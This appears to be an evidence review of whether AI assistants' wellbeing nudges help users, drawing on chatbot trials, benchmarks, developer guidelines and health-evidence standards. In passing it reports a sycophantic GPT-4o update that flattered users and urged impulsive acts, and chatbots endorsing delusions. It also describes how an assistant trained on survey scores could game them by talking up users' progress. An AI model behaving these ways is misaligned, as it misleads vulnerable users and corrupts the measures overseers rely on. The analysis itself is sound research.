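Kuta, Novak and colleagues compared a purpose-built app with a general-purpose assistant in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly divided adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment into three groups and analysed 147 of them. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused brief therapy. Another talked to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, and the third, the control group, used neither. After three weeks, wellbeing had risen slightly more with ChatMind (d = 0.12) and with ChatGPT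 (d = 0.20) than in the control group, but neither difference was significant. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly from each other on any measure.

This doesn't show that the chatbots work equally well. The interval for the difference between them on wellbeing runs from −0.44 to 0.29, so either could have a sizeable advantage. Kuta and colleagues intended the trial as a pilot, so they calculated their sample size to detect an effect of 1.24, which is larger than almost any reported in this literature.

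Scores on one depression questionnaire fell significantly in both chatbot groups, by 0.47 and 0.44 relative to the controls. Scores on a second depression questionnaire fell less, and those falls could easily be due to chance. The ChatGPT result seems to conflict with the French trial, in which personal conversations with AI left people more depressed. But Kuta and colleagues had only 60 people in their ChatGPT group and hadn't preregistered a prediction about that comparison, so the French result should carry much more weight.

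Clinical trials of AI therapy don't show that it would have large effects in healthy people. Patients have more room to improve than users who are already fairly content, and a fall in symptoms isn't the same as a rise in happiness. Foran cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced depression and distress but didn't significantly improve wellbeing. They also worked better for people with clinical or milder symptoms than for people without symptoms. A developer who uses results from depressed patients to justify a wellbeing prompt for everyone would probably overestimate its benefit.

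### Gratitude in the AI's words

A user can now ask an AI assistant to write her gratitude letter. This may remove the benefit if the exercise works by making people search their own lives for things to appreciate, but the benefit may survive if it comes from the letter reaching a friend. *Supporting Without Taking Over*, a November 2026 study, addresses this question by varying how an AI helps people write.

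The 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. In one version of the task, when the writer was inactive for 20 seconds, GPT-4o asked a question such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. In the other, it suggested the next words after about a second, and the writer could accept them by pressing one key. The researchers assigned both the kind of writing and the kind of help at random.

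People who got suggested text had a larger rise in positive feelings than those who got questions. Their balance of positive over negative feelings also improved, while it stayed flat or fell slightly in the question groups. Life satisfaction rose equally with both kinds of help, but more after a reflection than after a letter. Negative feelings rose across the whole study, whereas they fell in the gratitude megastudy. The advantage of suggested text is tentative because the researchers tested six outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and 16% of people in the question groups complained that the assistant was unavailable or never appeared.

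Even if the benefit is real, the study doesn't show that it survives when an AI does the writing. Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections, so most of them were still composing their own text. Those who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of the text, but their gains in wellbeing weren't significantly different. One participant found the suggestions "more fake and inauthentic", while another ignored most of them but said they prompted further thinking.

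The study also had no group that wrote without AI, a limitation noted in the paper. A better test would compare people who write alone, people who answer an AI's questions and people who send a letter drafted entirely by AI. It could also measure how recipients feel, since they may enjoy a thank-you letter less if they suspect a chatbot wrote it.

### Dropout, follow-up and developers

By the final survey, about a quarter of the students in the gratitude app trial had dropped out, along with 28% of participants in the Flourish trial, 37% in Kuta and colleagues' trial and 57% in the trial of Zenny. Researchers usually assume that people who left would have ended up much like similar people who stayed. In Foran's data on Zenny, those who left and those who stayed had nearly the same wellbeing at the start, but nobody knows how those who left felt a month later. If they hadn't improved at all,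 the average gain would be about 2.5 points instead of 5.9. Dropout is also evidence of how useful an app is, because its prompts can't do much for someone who has stopped opening it.

None of these trials followed people for more than a couple of weeks after the programme. Flourish was still available to students when they answered the last survey, and participants in the writing study answered theirs straight after writing. The trials therefore can't show whether an app builds a lasting habit or only gives people a brief lift while it is new. The gym megastudy is a reason to expect a brief lift, since few of its programmes had any measurable effect once they ended.

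Developers also helped test their own products. Besides the Flourish authors, the lead author of the ChatMind trial worked for the company that owns the app and had helped develop it. According to the paper, the company gave the researchers access to the app but had no influence on the design or analysis. The researchers who tested Zenny and the gratitude-writing system had also developed them. People tend to hope that what they built works, even if they have no financial stake in it.

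Such involvement doesn't guarantee a favourable result, as the trials of ChatMind and Zenny show, but it can affect a trial without any dishonesty. A company that wants to know whether its app is better than nothing will naturally choose a waiting list as the control, and one that believes in its product may describe it warmly to the treatment group. Flourish has the best results of these apps, but its trial combined close financial ties with an easy comparison, so it's hard to know how much the app itself contributed to those results. Its makers could find out by giving the control group an app with the same chatbot, reminders and badges but no wellbeing exercises, and paying an outside team to run the trial and survey the students again six months later.

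## What observation of users and tests of model behaviour can show

Trials take weeks and require participants to keep answering surveys. An AI company already has records of what millions of people type, and researchers can simulate thousands more conversations and have a model grade them. This evidence is easier to collect and sometimes very informative, but most of it can't show whether an assistant improves its users' lives.

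### Following users over time

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. They asked how often participants had used chatbots socially, including for regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had done so, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026).

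People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. This result depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later decline, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

That last finding is an example of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes first. If lonely people seek out chatbots, a one-off survey will show that chatbot users are lonelier even if the chatbots do them no harm. Repeated surveys show which change came first, but a third factor can still cause both. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as breakups and relocations, but that probably wouldn't capture a friendship that slowly fades.

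It isn't clear why the two measures disagree. The single question may pick up passing feelings that a more stable measure misses, or the result may be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Dismissing the result would still be a mistake, because it points in the same direction as the randomised French trial.

Dropout is a problem too. Only 979 people completed all four of Folk and Dunn's surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the companion app Character.AI, lost even more, with 1,182 people taking the first survey and 439 taking the second about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to return and adjusts the results accordingly. Such corrections work best when researchers know something that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their wellbeing,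 which is hard to find.

Developers can also survey their own users before and after they try a product. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, about their life satisfaction, sleep and relationships at the start and after four weeks. Three of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, Ash's developer, and there was no control group. Suppose people download such an app when their life satisfaction is 0.5 standard deviations below average, and scores four weeks apart correlate at 0.7. Their expected score after four weeks is 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35, so they would improve by 0.15 standard deviations on average even if the app did nothing. That is close to the whole benefit that large trials suggest for a brief happiness exercise. Van Swearingen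 and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their design falls well short of supporting an advertisement that credits the app with such an improvement.

### Real ChatGPT conversations

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how people use ChatGPT when nobody has assigned them a topic. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, they had a language model check over three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers also collected 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey and linked them to users' accounts.

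Survey answers from about 400 users could be compared with the cues in their conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they sought support or expressed affection, which suggests that the automated labels have some validity. But the survey mainly asked how people saw ChatGPT, so the comparison reveals little about whether their lives were getting better or worse. People who answered the pop-up survey may also differ from those who closed it.

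The same research contains a clear case of self-selection, in which people choose their own condition and the choice reflects how they already differ. In ordinary use, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. That difference alone cannot show whether a human-sounding voice draws people into emotional conversations. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text in their four-week trial, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

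Observation is better at showing how unevenly people use a product. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered most of the emotional labels, but a few triggered them in over half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group, and a trial with a thousand ordinary participants might include very few of them.

Records of individual cases can also reveal harm too rare for a trial to detect. The Decoder recounts a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway, so the number alone doesn't show how many crises the chatbot caused. But a transcript in which a model endorses a delusion gives developers good reason to change the model without waiting for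 a trial.

### Benchmarks for flourishing

Several benchmarks now score models on how well they support users' wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes an early one, with 1,229 questions in areas such as relationships, meaning and happiness. Language models instructed to act as experts in each area grade the open-ended answers.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is much broader and tests whole conversations. Its 809 criteria come from 26 benchmarks. Outside experts submitted some of these, and others were adapted from earlier work, including the flourishing benchmark. Claude Opus 5 drafted the criteria, and researchers reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote three scenarios for each criterion, with a teenage and an adult version of each. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the tested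 model had shown the behaviour in question.

The criteria cover 460 desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 harmful ones, such as encouraging social isolation. A model passes a criterion by showing the desirable behaviour or avoiding the harmful one. The table gives pass rates for seven of the ten models, with separate columns for psychological criteria, which include mental health, learning and personal agency.

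| Model | Desirable, all | Harmful, all | Desirable, psychological | Harmful, psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 73.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 70.9% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 69.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 68.5% | 41.5% |
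| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 59.4% | 23.6% |

Models differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour than in showing desirable behaviour. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. Reviewers thought the model was under significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled.

Some criteria would also be awkward to apply to wellbeing nudges. Only 1.7% of conversations passed the test of not inviting the user to continue or come back. An assistant that suggests a gratitude list and offers to ask tomorrow how it went might well fail this test, although reminders and follow-up are part of most programmes that have been shown to help. The same suggestion could also be scored up for encouraging healthy coping and down for steering the user.

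The grading is reasonably consistent but has weaknesses. On four criteria that several outside experts rated, the judge agreed with the majority in 83% of cases. The experts agreed with one another only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion, so some criteria may have no settled answer for the judge to match. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested, and it and the related model Terra had the two highest overall scores in both categories. Those scores may be accurate, but they would be more credible if the judge came from another company.

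Even perfect grading would measure only how the model behaves. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. The simulated user has no life outside the conversation, so the test can't measure later changes such as better sleep or more contact with family. Li and colleagues' student trial shows how much behaviour and outcomes can differ. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, although a grader looking for empathy would presumably have preferred the chatbot's transcripts.

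Testing behaviour makes more sense when a bad reply is plainly dangerous. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday stress as well as emergencies. Nobody needs a trial to know that a model shouldn't encourage a suicidal user to harm herself, but whether it should suggest a gratitude list to a stressed user depends on how the list affects her, which experts can't judge from a transcript.

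Researchers could find out whether benchmark scores predict outcomes by randomly assigning people to high- and low-scoring models and measuring their wellbeing months later. They would need to test finished products, because a developer's instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that on HumaneBench, one of the sources for ImpactBench, many of the 15 models scored higher when told to prioritise humane principles, and most became harmful when told to disregard them.

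### Ratings and return visits

Companies also learn from what users like and how often they come back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

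OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users in an A/B test, which shows different versions of a product to different people. The company says such tests track measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its admission that users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers had felt something was off. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back.

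A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a reply before she has acted on it. Return visits are even harder to interpret. A user may come back because the last conversation helped, because her problem is no better, or because she now habitually asks the assistant instead of a friend. If the assistant's advice helps her reconcile with her sister, she may have less reason to return. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned a more sycophantic chatbot were more likely to return to it but less satisfied with in-person contact. A company that judged these chatbots by return visits would have chosen the worse one.

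### Randomised tests on a company's own users

A company can use the same A/B testing system to study wellbeing by changing what it measures. It could show a break reminder or gratitude suggestion to a random half of a group, show the other half a neutral message, and ask both halves about their lives some weeks later. This would test unrequested suggestions, which none of the chatbot trials tested.

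The effects would probably be small, but large companies have enough users to detect them. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For an average effect of 0.04, as in the earlier example of a nudge that one user in five follows, the test needs about 9,800 answers per group. If 5% of people answer the survey, the company has to invite about 392,000 people in total. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so this would be about 0.04% of them. The company could also include extra heavy users, to check whether a prompt that helps most people harms those who rely on the assistant most.

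Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and consent to experiments on their emotional wellbeing. Asking for consent first would also improve the test, because a company that invites and surveys people before randomising them can see who drops out of each group. But volunteers may respond better to a nudge than other users do, and they know that the company is studying their wellbeing. The company could reduce the second problem by not telling them which message it is testing until the test ends.

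Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer of a general-purpose assistant has run such a test, because companies don't have to publish their product experiments. OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT comes fairly close, and the company published its unflattering findings about heavy use. But the participants were paid recruits using accounts created for the study, and every group used a chatbot. Companies that run wellbeing tests should register them publicly beforehand, so that outsiders can see which results they leave out.

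## What developers say their assistants should do about users' wellbeing

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how they want their assistants to behave. Both companies want an assistant that considers users' long-term interests without deciding for them how to live. They defend this mainly with arguments about trust and respect, not with evidence that it makes users' lives better. Two groups of researchers, one of which includes employees of both companies, want developers to go further and train models to help people flourish.

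### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. It contains few strict rules because Anthropic thinks good judgment works better in situations nobody anticipated.

Anthropic says Claude should attend to five things when it helps someone: the person's immediate request, their deeper goals, their unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. Claude should give appropriate weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic or dishonest. In Anthropic's example, a user says their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code, and Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". That wording makes unrequested suggestions optional, so Claude could offer the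 gratitude list to the user with the awful week or leave it out.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

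This test is sensible but hard to apply. Claude has to guess what someone would endorse, often from a single conversation, and the person may not know how the habit affects them. Many participants in the large French trial found their daily AI conversations pleasant and would probably have endorsed them even as they became lonelier.

Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off" and to feel that Claude has had a good effect on their lives. Both are feelings, and the student trial of the chatbot Sam showed that feeling better off after a conversation is a poor guide to later outcomes.

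Askell and colleagues tell Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life when judging what is good for people. For example, they write that people generally see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty and encouraging real connection as signs of care. These passages cite no studies of users' outcomes. The lack of studies hardly matters for manipulation, since people can object to it whatever its effect on their life satisfaction. But accumulated wisdom is a weaker basis for telling a user that a particular habit will make her happier. Gratitude, meditation, exercise and time in nature are all traditionally recommended, but Folk and Dunn found much better experimental support for gratitude than for the other three.

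Anthropic believes that training a model on even a narrow behaviour often changes the model's broader understanding of what it is. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If Anthropic is right, training an assistant to suggest breaks or breathing exercises at every sign of stress may also change how the assistant understands itself. Askell and colleagues present the claim about narrow training as their current understanding and don't cite an experiment for it.

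Businesses that build products on Claude can also restrict what it discusses. Anthropic says Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even when a user asks to. The same model may therefore support a stressed user in one app and change the subject in another.

In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, quotes users to illustrate the benefits to individuals. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. A worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Stories like this show how an assistant could improve someone's life, but not how often it does. They come from people who chose to use Claude, and there is no comparison group. This worker also benefited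 from help with work and decided how to spend the time saved, so an assistant can help people in this way without advising them how to live.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now structure the guidance: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and showing care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

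The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage of the spec most relevant to nudging. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval. It also doesn't want one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it says risks paternalism. GPT should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information, an overlooked consequence or a chance to think longer. If a user wants to send an angry email, GPT can point out that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

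Both companies ask their models to predict what a user would think on reflection. Anthropic uses the prediction to judge which kinds of reliance are acceptable, while OpenAI lets GPT use it to prompt the user to reflect. Under OpenAI's approach, GPT could presumably ask the user with the awful week whether she wants ideas for feeling better, but it shouldn't keep steering her toward a gratitude list just because it expects her to be thankful later.

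This is close to OpenAI's earlier position. In February 2025 it already wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to help people make their own best decisions. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI classed as style guidance. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example has this problem, because most people already know they might regret sending one. A harder case would be a user who spends every evening talking to GPT, says she is happy with that and has stopped mentioning her friends.

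OpenAI's new guidance on memory could make nudges harder to notice. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This avoids clumsy replies, but a user may not realise that GPT suggested calling a friend because of something she said a month ago. In the UK advice trial, people were slightly more likely to report following advice when the model had their personal information, so this kind of tailoring may affect whether users act on a nudge.

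In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues from the importance of human agency and cites no evidence about outcomes. OpenAI doesn't need a trial to justify respecting people's choices, but it would need evidence to show that GPT strengthens people's ability to choose and act for themselves. A trial could measure, for example, whether people who discuss a decision with GPT regret it less often or become worse at making decisions alone.

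KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* similarly warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow its ideals. The Model Spec and the constitution are therefore good evidence of what the companies intend, but less so of what users encounter.

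### Product measures and users' complaints

OpenAI has also added a break reminder with a "helpful" button. Clicks on the button show whether people like the reminder, but not whether they go to bed earlier or feel better the next day.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that ChatGPT should guide people toward friends, family or a mental health professional when appropriate. OpenAI also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it. In October 2025, OpenAI appointed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it.

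Clinicians are well placed to recognise a reply that encourages a lonely user to drop her remaining friends, and a test based on their judgment can identify models that give such replies. But neither the clinicians nor the test can show whether users talk to a friend after a model asks, "Have you talked to a friend about this?"

Users don't always welcome such changes. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for a new kind of wellbeing mode, notes that users complained when an assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. The second complaints came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many people wanted the older model back. They objected to losing a warm companion, not to being told to rest, so the episode is only indirect evidence about nudges. Complaints also come from the people who feel most strongly. A change can be unpopular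 and still good for users, just as the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments was popular but had worse results than the neutral one.

Still, a suggestion can do harm by annoying the user. Anderson and colleagues warn of reactance, the tendency to resist when somebody seems to be limiting one's freedom. A suggestion to sleep may just irritate a student who is finishing an essay at 2 a.m. A developer that measures only the benefits to people who accept the suggestion will miss this.

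### Flourishing as a technical target

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want developers to train for human flourishing and measure it. The authors come from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions, but their paper is a research agenda, not company policy. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as twentieth-century psychology concentrated on illness. A model can pass every safety test and still flatter people, distract them or leave them dependent. They want alignment research to broaden as psychology did when positive psychology emerged.

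Laukkonen and colleagues illustrate positive alignment with attractors, which are states a system tends to move toward, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Safety training keeps a model out of bad valleys, such as manipulation, but leaves it on a wide plain where its behaviour is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would add good valleys for the model to settle into. They hypothesise that this might prevent problems such as sycophancy without developers having to fix each one separately. The valleys are a metaphor rather than a fitted model.

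The proposals cover every stage of training. Developers would add more examples of wise and prosocial conversation to the training data, train on interactions that last much longer than one chat, and give models memories that separate a user's lasting projects from passing impulses.

One danger is that a company would decide what a good life is and push everyone toward it. Laukkonen and colleagues respond by distinguishing "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher-order goals (what they want to want), from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. They add that people who prefer a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

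The distinction makes some cases easy to classify. If a user asks an assistant to hold her to a running plan, a reminder to run is guidance she has consented to. If a company decides that its users should exercise more and has the assistant bring it up, the company is imposing a goal, however gently. The gratitude suggestion on Friday night is harder to place. The user presumably wants to feel better, but she hasn't asked the assistant to work on it. Default settings raise a similar problem, since someone who never opens the settings menu has given little consent to them.

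Stated goals can also go out of date. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to resist a user's short-term preferences, when needed, if they conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. They describe memory systems that could act as "curators of the user's flourishing". But a user who skips her run may be lazy, injured or no longer interested in running. An assistant that treats her new preference as an impulse is guessing, and OpenAI tells GPT not to treat that kind of guess as a decision.

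Users who consent to a nudge have chosen its goal, but the nudge may still do little to achieve it. The user with the awful week could switch on a setting that invites suggestions for feeling happier, and the gratitude list would still have an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations at best. Laukkonen and colleagues compare an AI system to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients make the final choice but benefit from the professional's superior knowledge. The comparison works only where the system has such knowledge, and nobody has it for many happiness exercises.

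They want researchers to study the same people over time to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. Researchers would track autonomy, skills and resilience as well as mood and loneliness, which would be a large improvement on most benchmarks. Long studies are slow, so they also want short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing, such as an immediate change in a user's sense of autonomy, competence or connection to others.

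Such shortcuts need testing before anyone relies on them. Suppose that people's sense of autonomy correlates at 0.5 with their life satisfaction six months later, and that a prompt raises autonomy by 0.2 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 0.1 standard deviations in life satisfaction, which is right only if the whole correlation comes from autonomy causing later satisfaction and the prompt has no other effects. If people with good jobs tend to have more of both, the prompt could raise autonomy without raising satisfaction. Researchers can check the prediction only by running trials that measure both.

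Laukkonen and colleagues are less careful about the psychology they take as their model. They write that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms and help prevent them, and they hope that positive alignment will have similar benefits. But White and colleagues' corrected estimates for depression were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The claim could still be right for some programmes for patients, which may do better than brief exercises. Laukkonen and colleagues don't mention publication bias or small studies when they draw the analogy or discuss measurement. This omission is significant because positive psychology exercises spread widely before anyone had tested most of them in large trials, and AI developers could repeat the mistake much faster.

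### An opt-in wellbeing mode

In a narrower proposal, Anderson and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto, call for every provider of language models to offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to switch this mode on, and the ordinary assistant could stay as it is.

Anderson and colleagues start from how developers train assistants. Raters choose the better of two replies, and training makes replies like it more likely. This works well for code or summaries, which people can judge on the spot, but badly for life advice, whose consequences appear weeks later. They imagine someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated for weeks, it may keep the user from looking honestly at the situation. A rater who sees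 one exchange at a time will not penalise it.

In the new mode, users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it. This is a fairly concrete form of consented guidance. Anderson and colleagues concede that it doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people. They want outsiders to be able to audit these choices.

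They are also more specific about measurement. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and would add questions about the particular decision or habit. Providers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the mode, then to train it if the measures proved valid.

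Training on delayed answers is hard because one score has to be divided among many replies. Anderson and colleagues describe three approaches. The cheapest rewards behaviour in each reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, but researchers would first have to show that this behaviour leads to better outcomes. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how things turned out. Between these, developers could train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If Φ(t) is its prediction after t replies, the assistant gets a bonus for each reply of

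Φ(t + 1) − Φ(t).

A reply that improves the predicted outcome therefore earns a bonus straight away. When the conversation ends, developers set the prediction to zero and use the real follow-up score instead. The bonuses add up to −Φ(0), the negative of the first prediction, because all the predictions in between cancel. This total depends only on the user's situation at the start, so the bonuses speed up learning without changing which conversations score best overall.

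As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, this technique doesn't help a developer choose the right outcome. If the outcome is a questionnaire score, the assistant learns to raise it, which it could do by improving people's lives or by telling them, shortly before the survey, how much progress they have made. In a trial, a demand effect makes the results misleading, but in training the assistant would be rewarded for producing one. Anderson and colleagues want developers to put explicit limits on manipulation, though encouragement that is slightly too optimistic would be hard to detect.

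The answers would also be very noisy. If two users have conversations that differ in quality by 0.2 standard deviations, the user who had the better one will report the higher score only about 56% of the time. With a difference of 0.04, that falls to 51%. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still learn from such data, but a small developer probably couldn't.

Anderson and colleagues cite the UK trial in which people followed AI advice without lasting gains, and they warn that a brief lift in mood may not last because people often get used to improvements. But they don't discuss publication bias, and they are less demanding of evidence that favours particular habits. They support the claim that encouraging kindness can improve wellbeing with a 2012 experiment on schoolchildren aged nine to 11. Children who did kind acts became happier, but so did the control group, who visited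 places they liked. The clear advantage of kindness was that classmates liked those children more. Providers who follow the proposal's advice on measurement should be able to discover such mistakes in their own products if they also randomise who gets which suggestion. Anderson and colleagues ask for follow-up surveys and repeated evaluations, but not for a control group.

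## Standards of evidence already used for health products, advertising and policy

Companies that sell treatments or advertise health benefits already have to meet standards of evidence set by others. These standards differ widely in what evidence they require, but most apply only when a company has stated a purpose for its product or made a claim about it. Researchers have also built scales for rating evidence, which are voluntary but can be applied to any claim.

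### NICE's tiers for digital health products

The *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last revised in August 2022) is the official standard that best fits wellbeing nudges. It was published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for. The framework sorts products into three tiers by risk. Tier A covers systems that save money or staff time. Tier B includes symptom diaries, messaging services and general health information, such as an app that gives everyone the same tips on sleep. Tier C covers software that diagnoses, treats or informs care, as well as software that uses behaviour change techniques to give people personalised guidance on healthy living.

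Only companies with tier C products have to show that the product is effective. Companies with tier B products must keep their health information accurate, have experts review it regularly and show that British professionals find the product credible. All companies also need real-world evidence from the UK, but a statement from a pilot site that users accepted the product and outcomes improved may be enough.

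An app that suggests the same gratitude list to all its users every night would therefore belong in tier B. An assistant that picks the list for a user after reading about their missed deadline and quarrel with a sister looks more like tier C. The exercise is the same, but NICE sets its demands by risk, and people may be more willing to act on advice that seems meant for them. The UK advice trial gives slight support to this last point.

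Even in tier C, NICE's demands on products that give personalised lifestyle guidance are modest. Their makers can rely on an evaluation of how useful the product is in practice, whereas a company that sells a treatment needs at least one high-quality experiment or quasi-experiment, preferably a randomised trial against something the NHS already offers. However, NICE wants studies of the product itself, and a company that cites research on similar products has to explain why the results apply to its own. The developer of an AI assistant therefore couldn't simply cite the gratitude megastudy, because its participants had no AI to suggest the exercise.

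The framework is voluntary, even for NHS bodies, and is relevant only when one of them is considering buying a product. Nobody applies it to an assistant that people download for themselves. An archived copy of NICE's *Digital health* page from May 2026 still directs developers to the framework. In February 2026, NHS England revised a separate checklist for digital products to bring it closer to NICE's approach, according to HTN's *Digital technology assessment criteria refreshed to create simpler more trusted pathway* (2026).

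### The FDA's line between wellness and medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence from makers of medical devices and almost none from makers of wellness products. Congress wrote part of this distinction into law in 2016, when it decided that software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January to replace a 2019 version, explains how the agency interprets the distinction.

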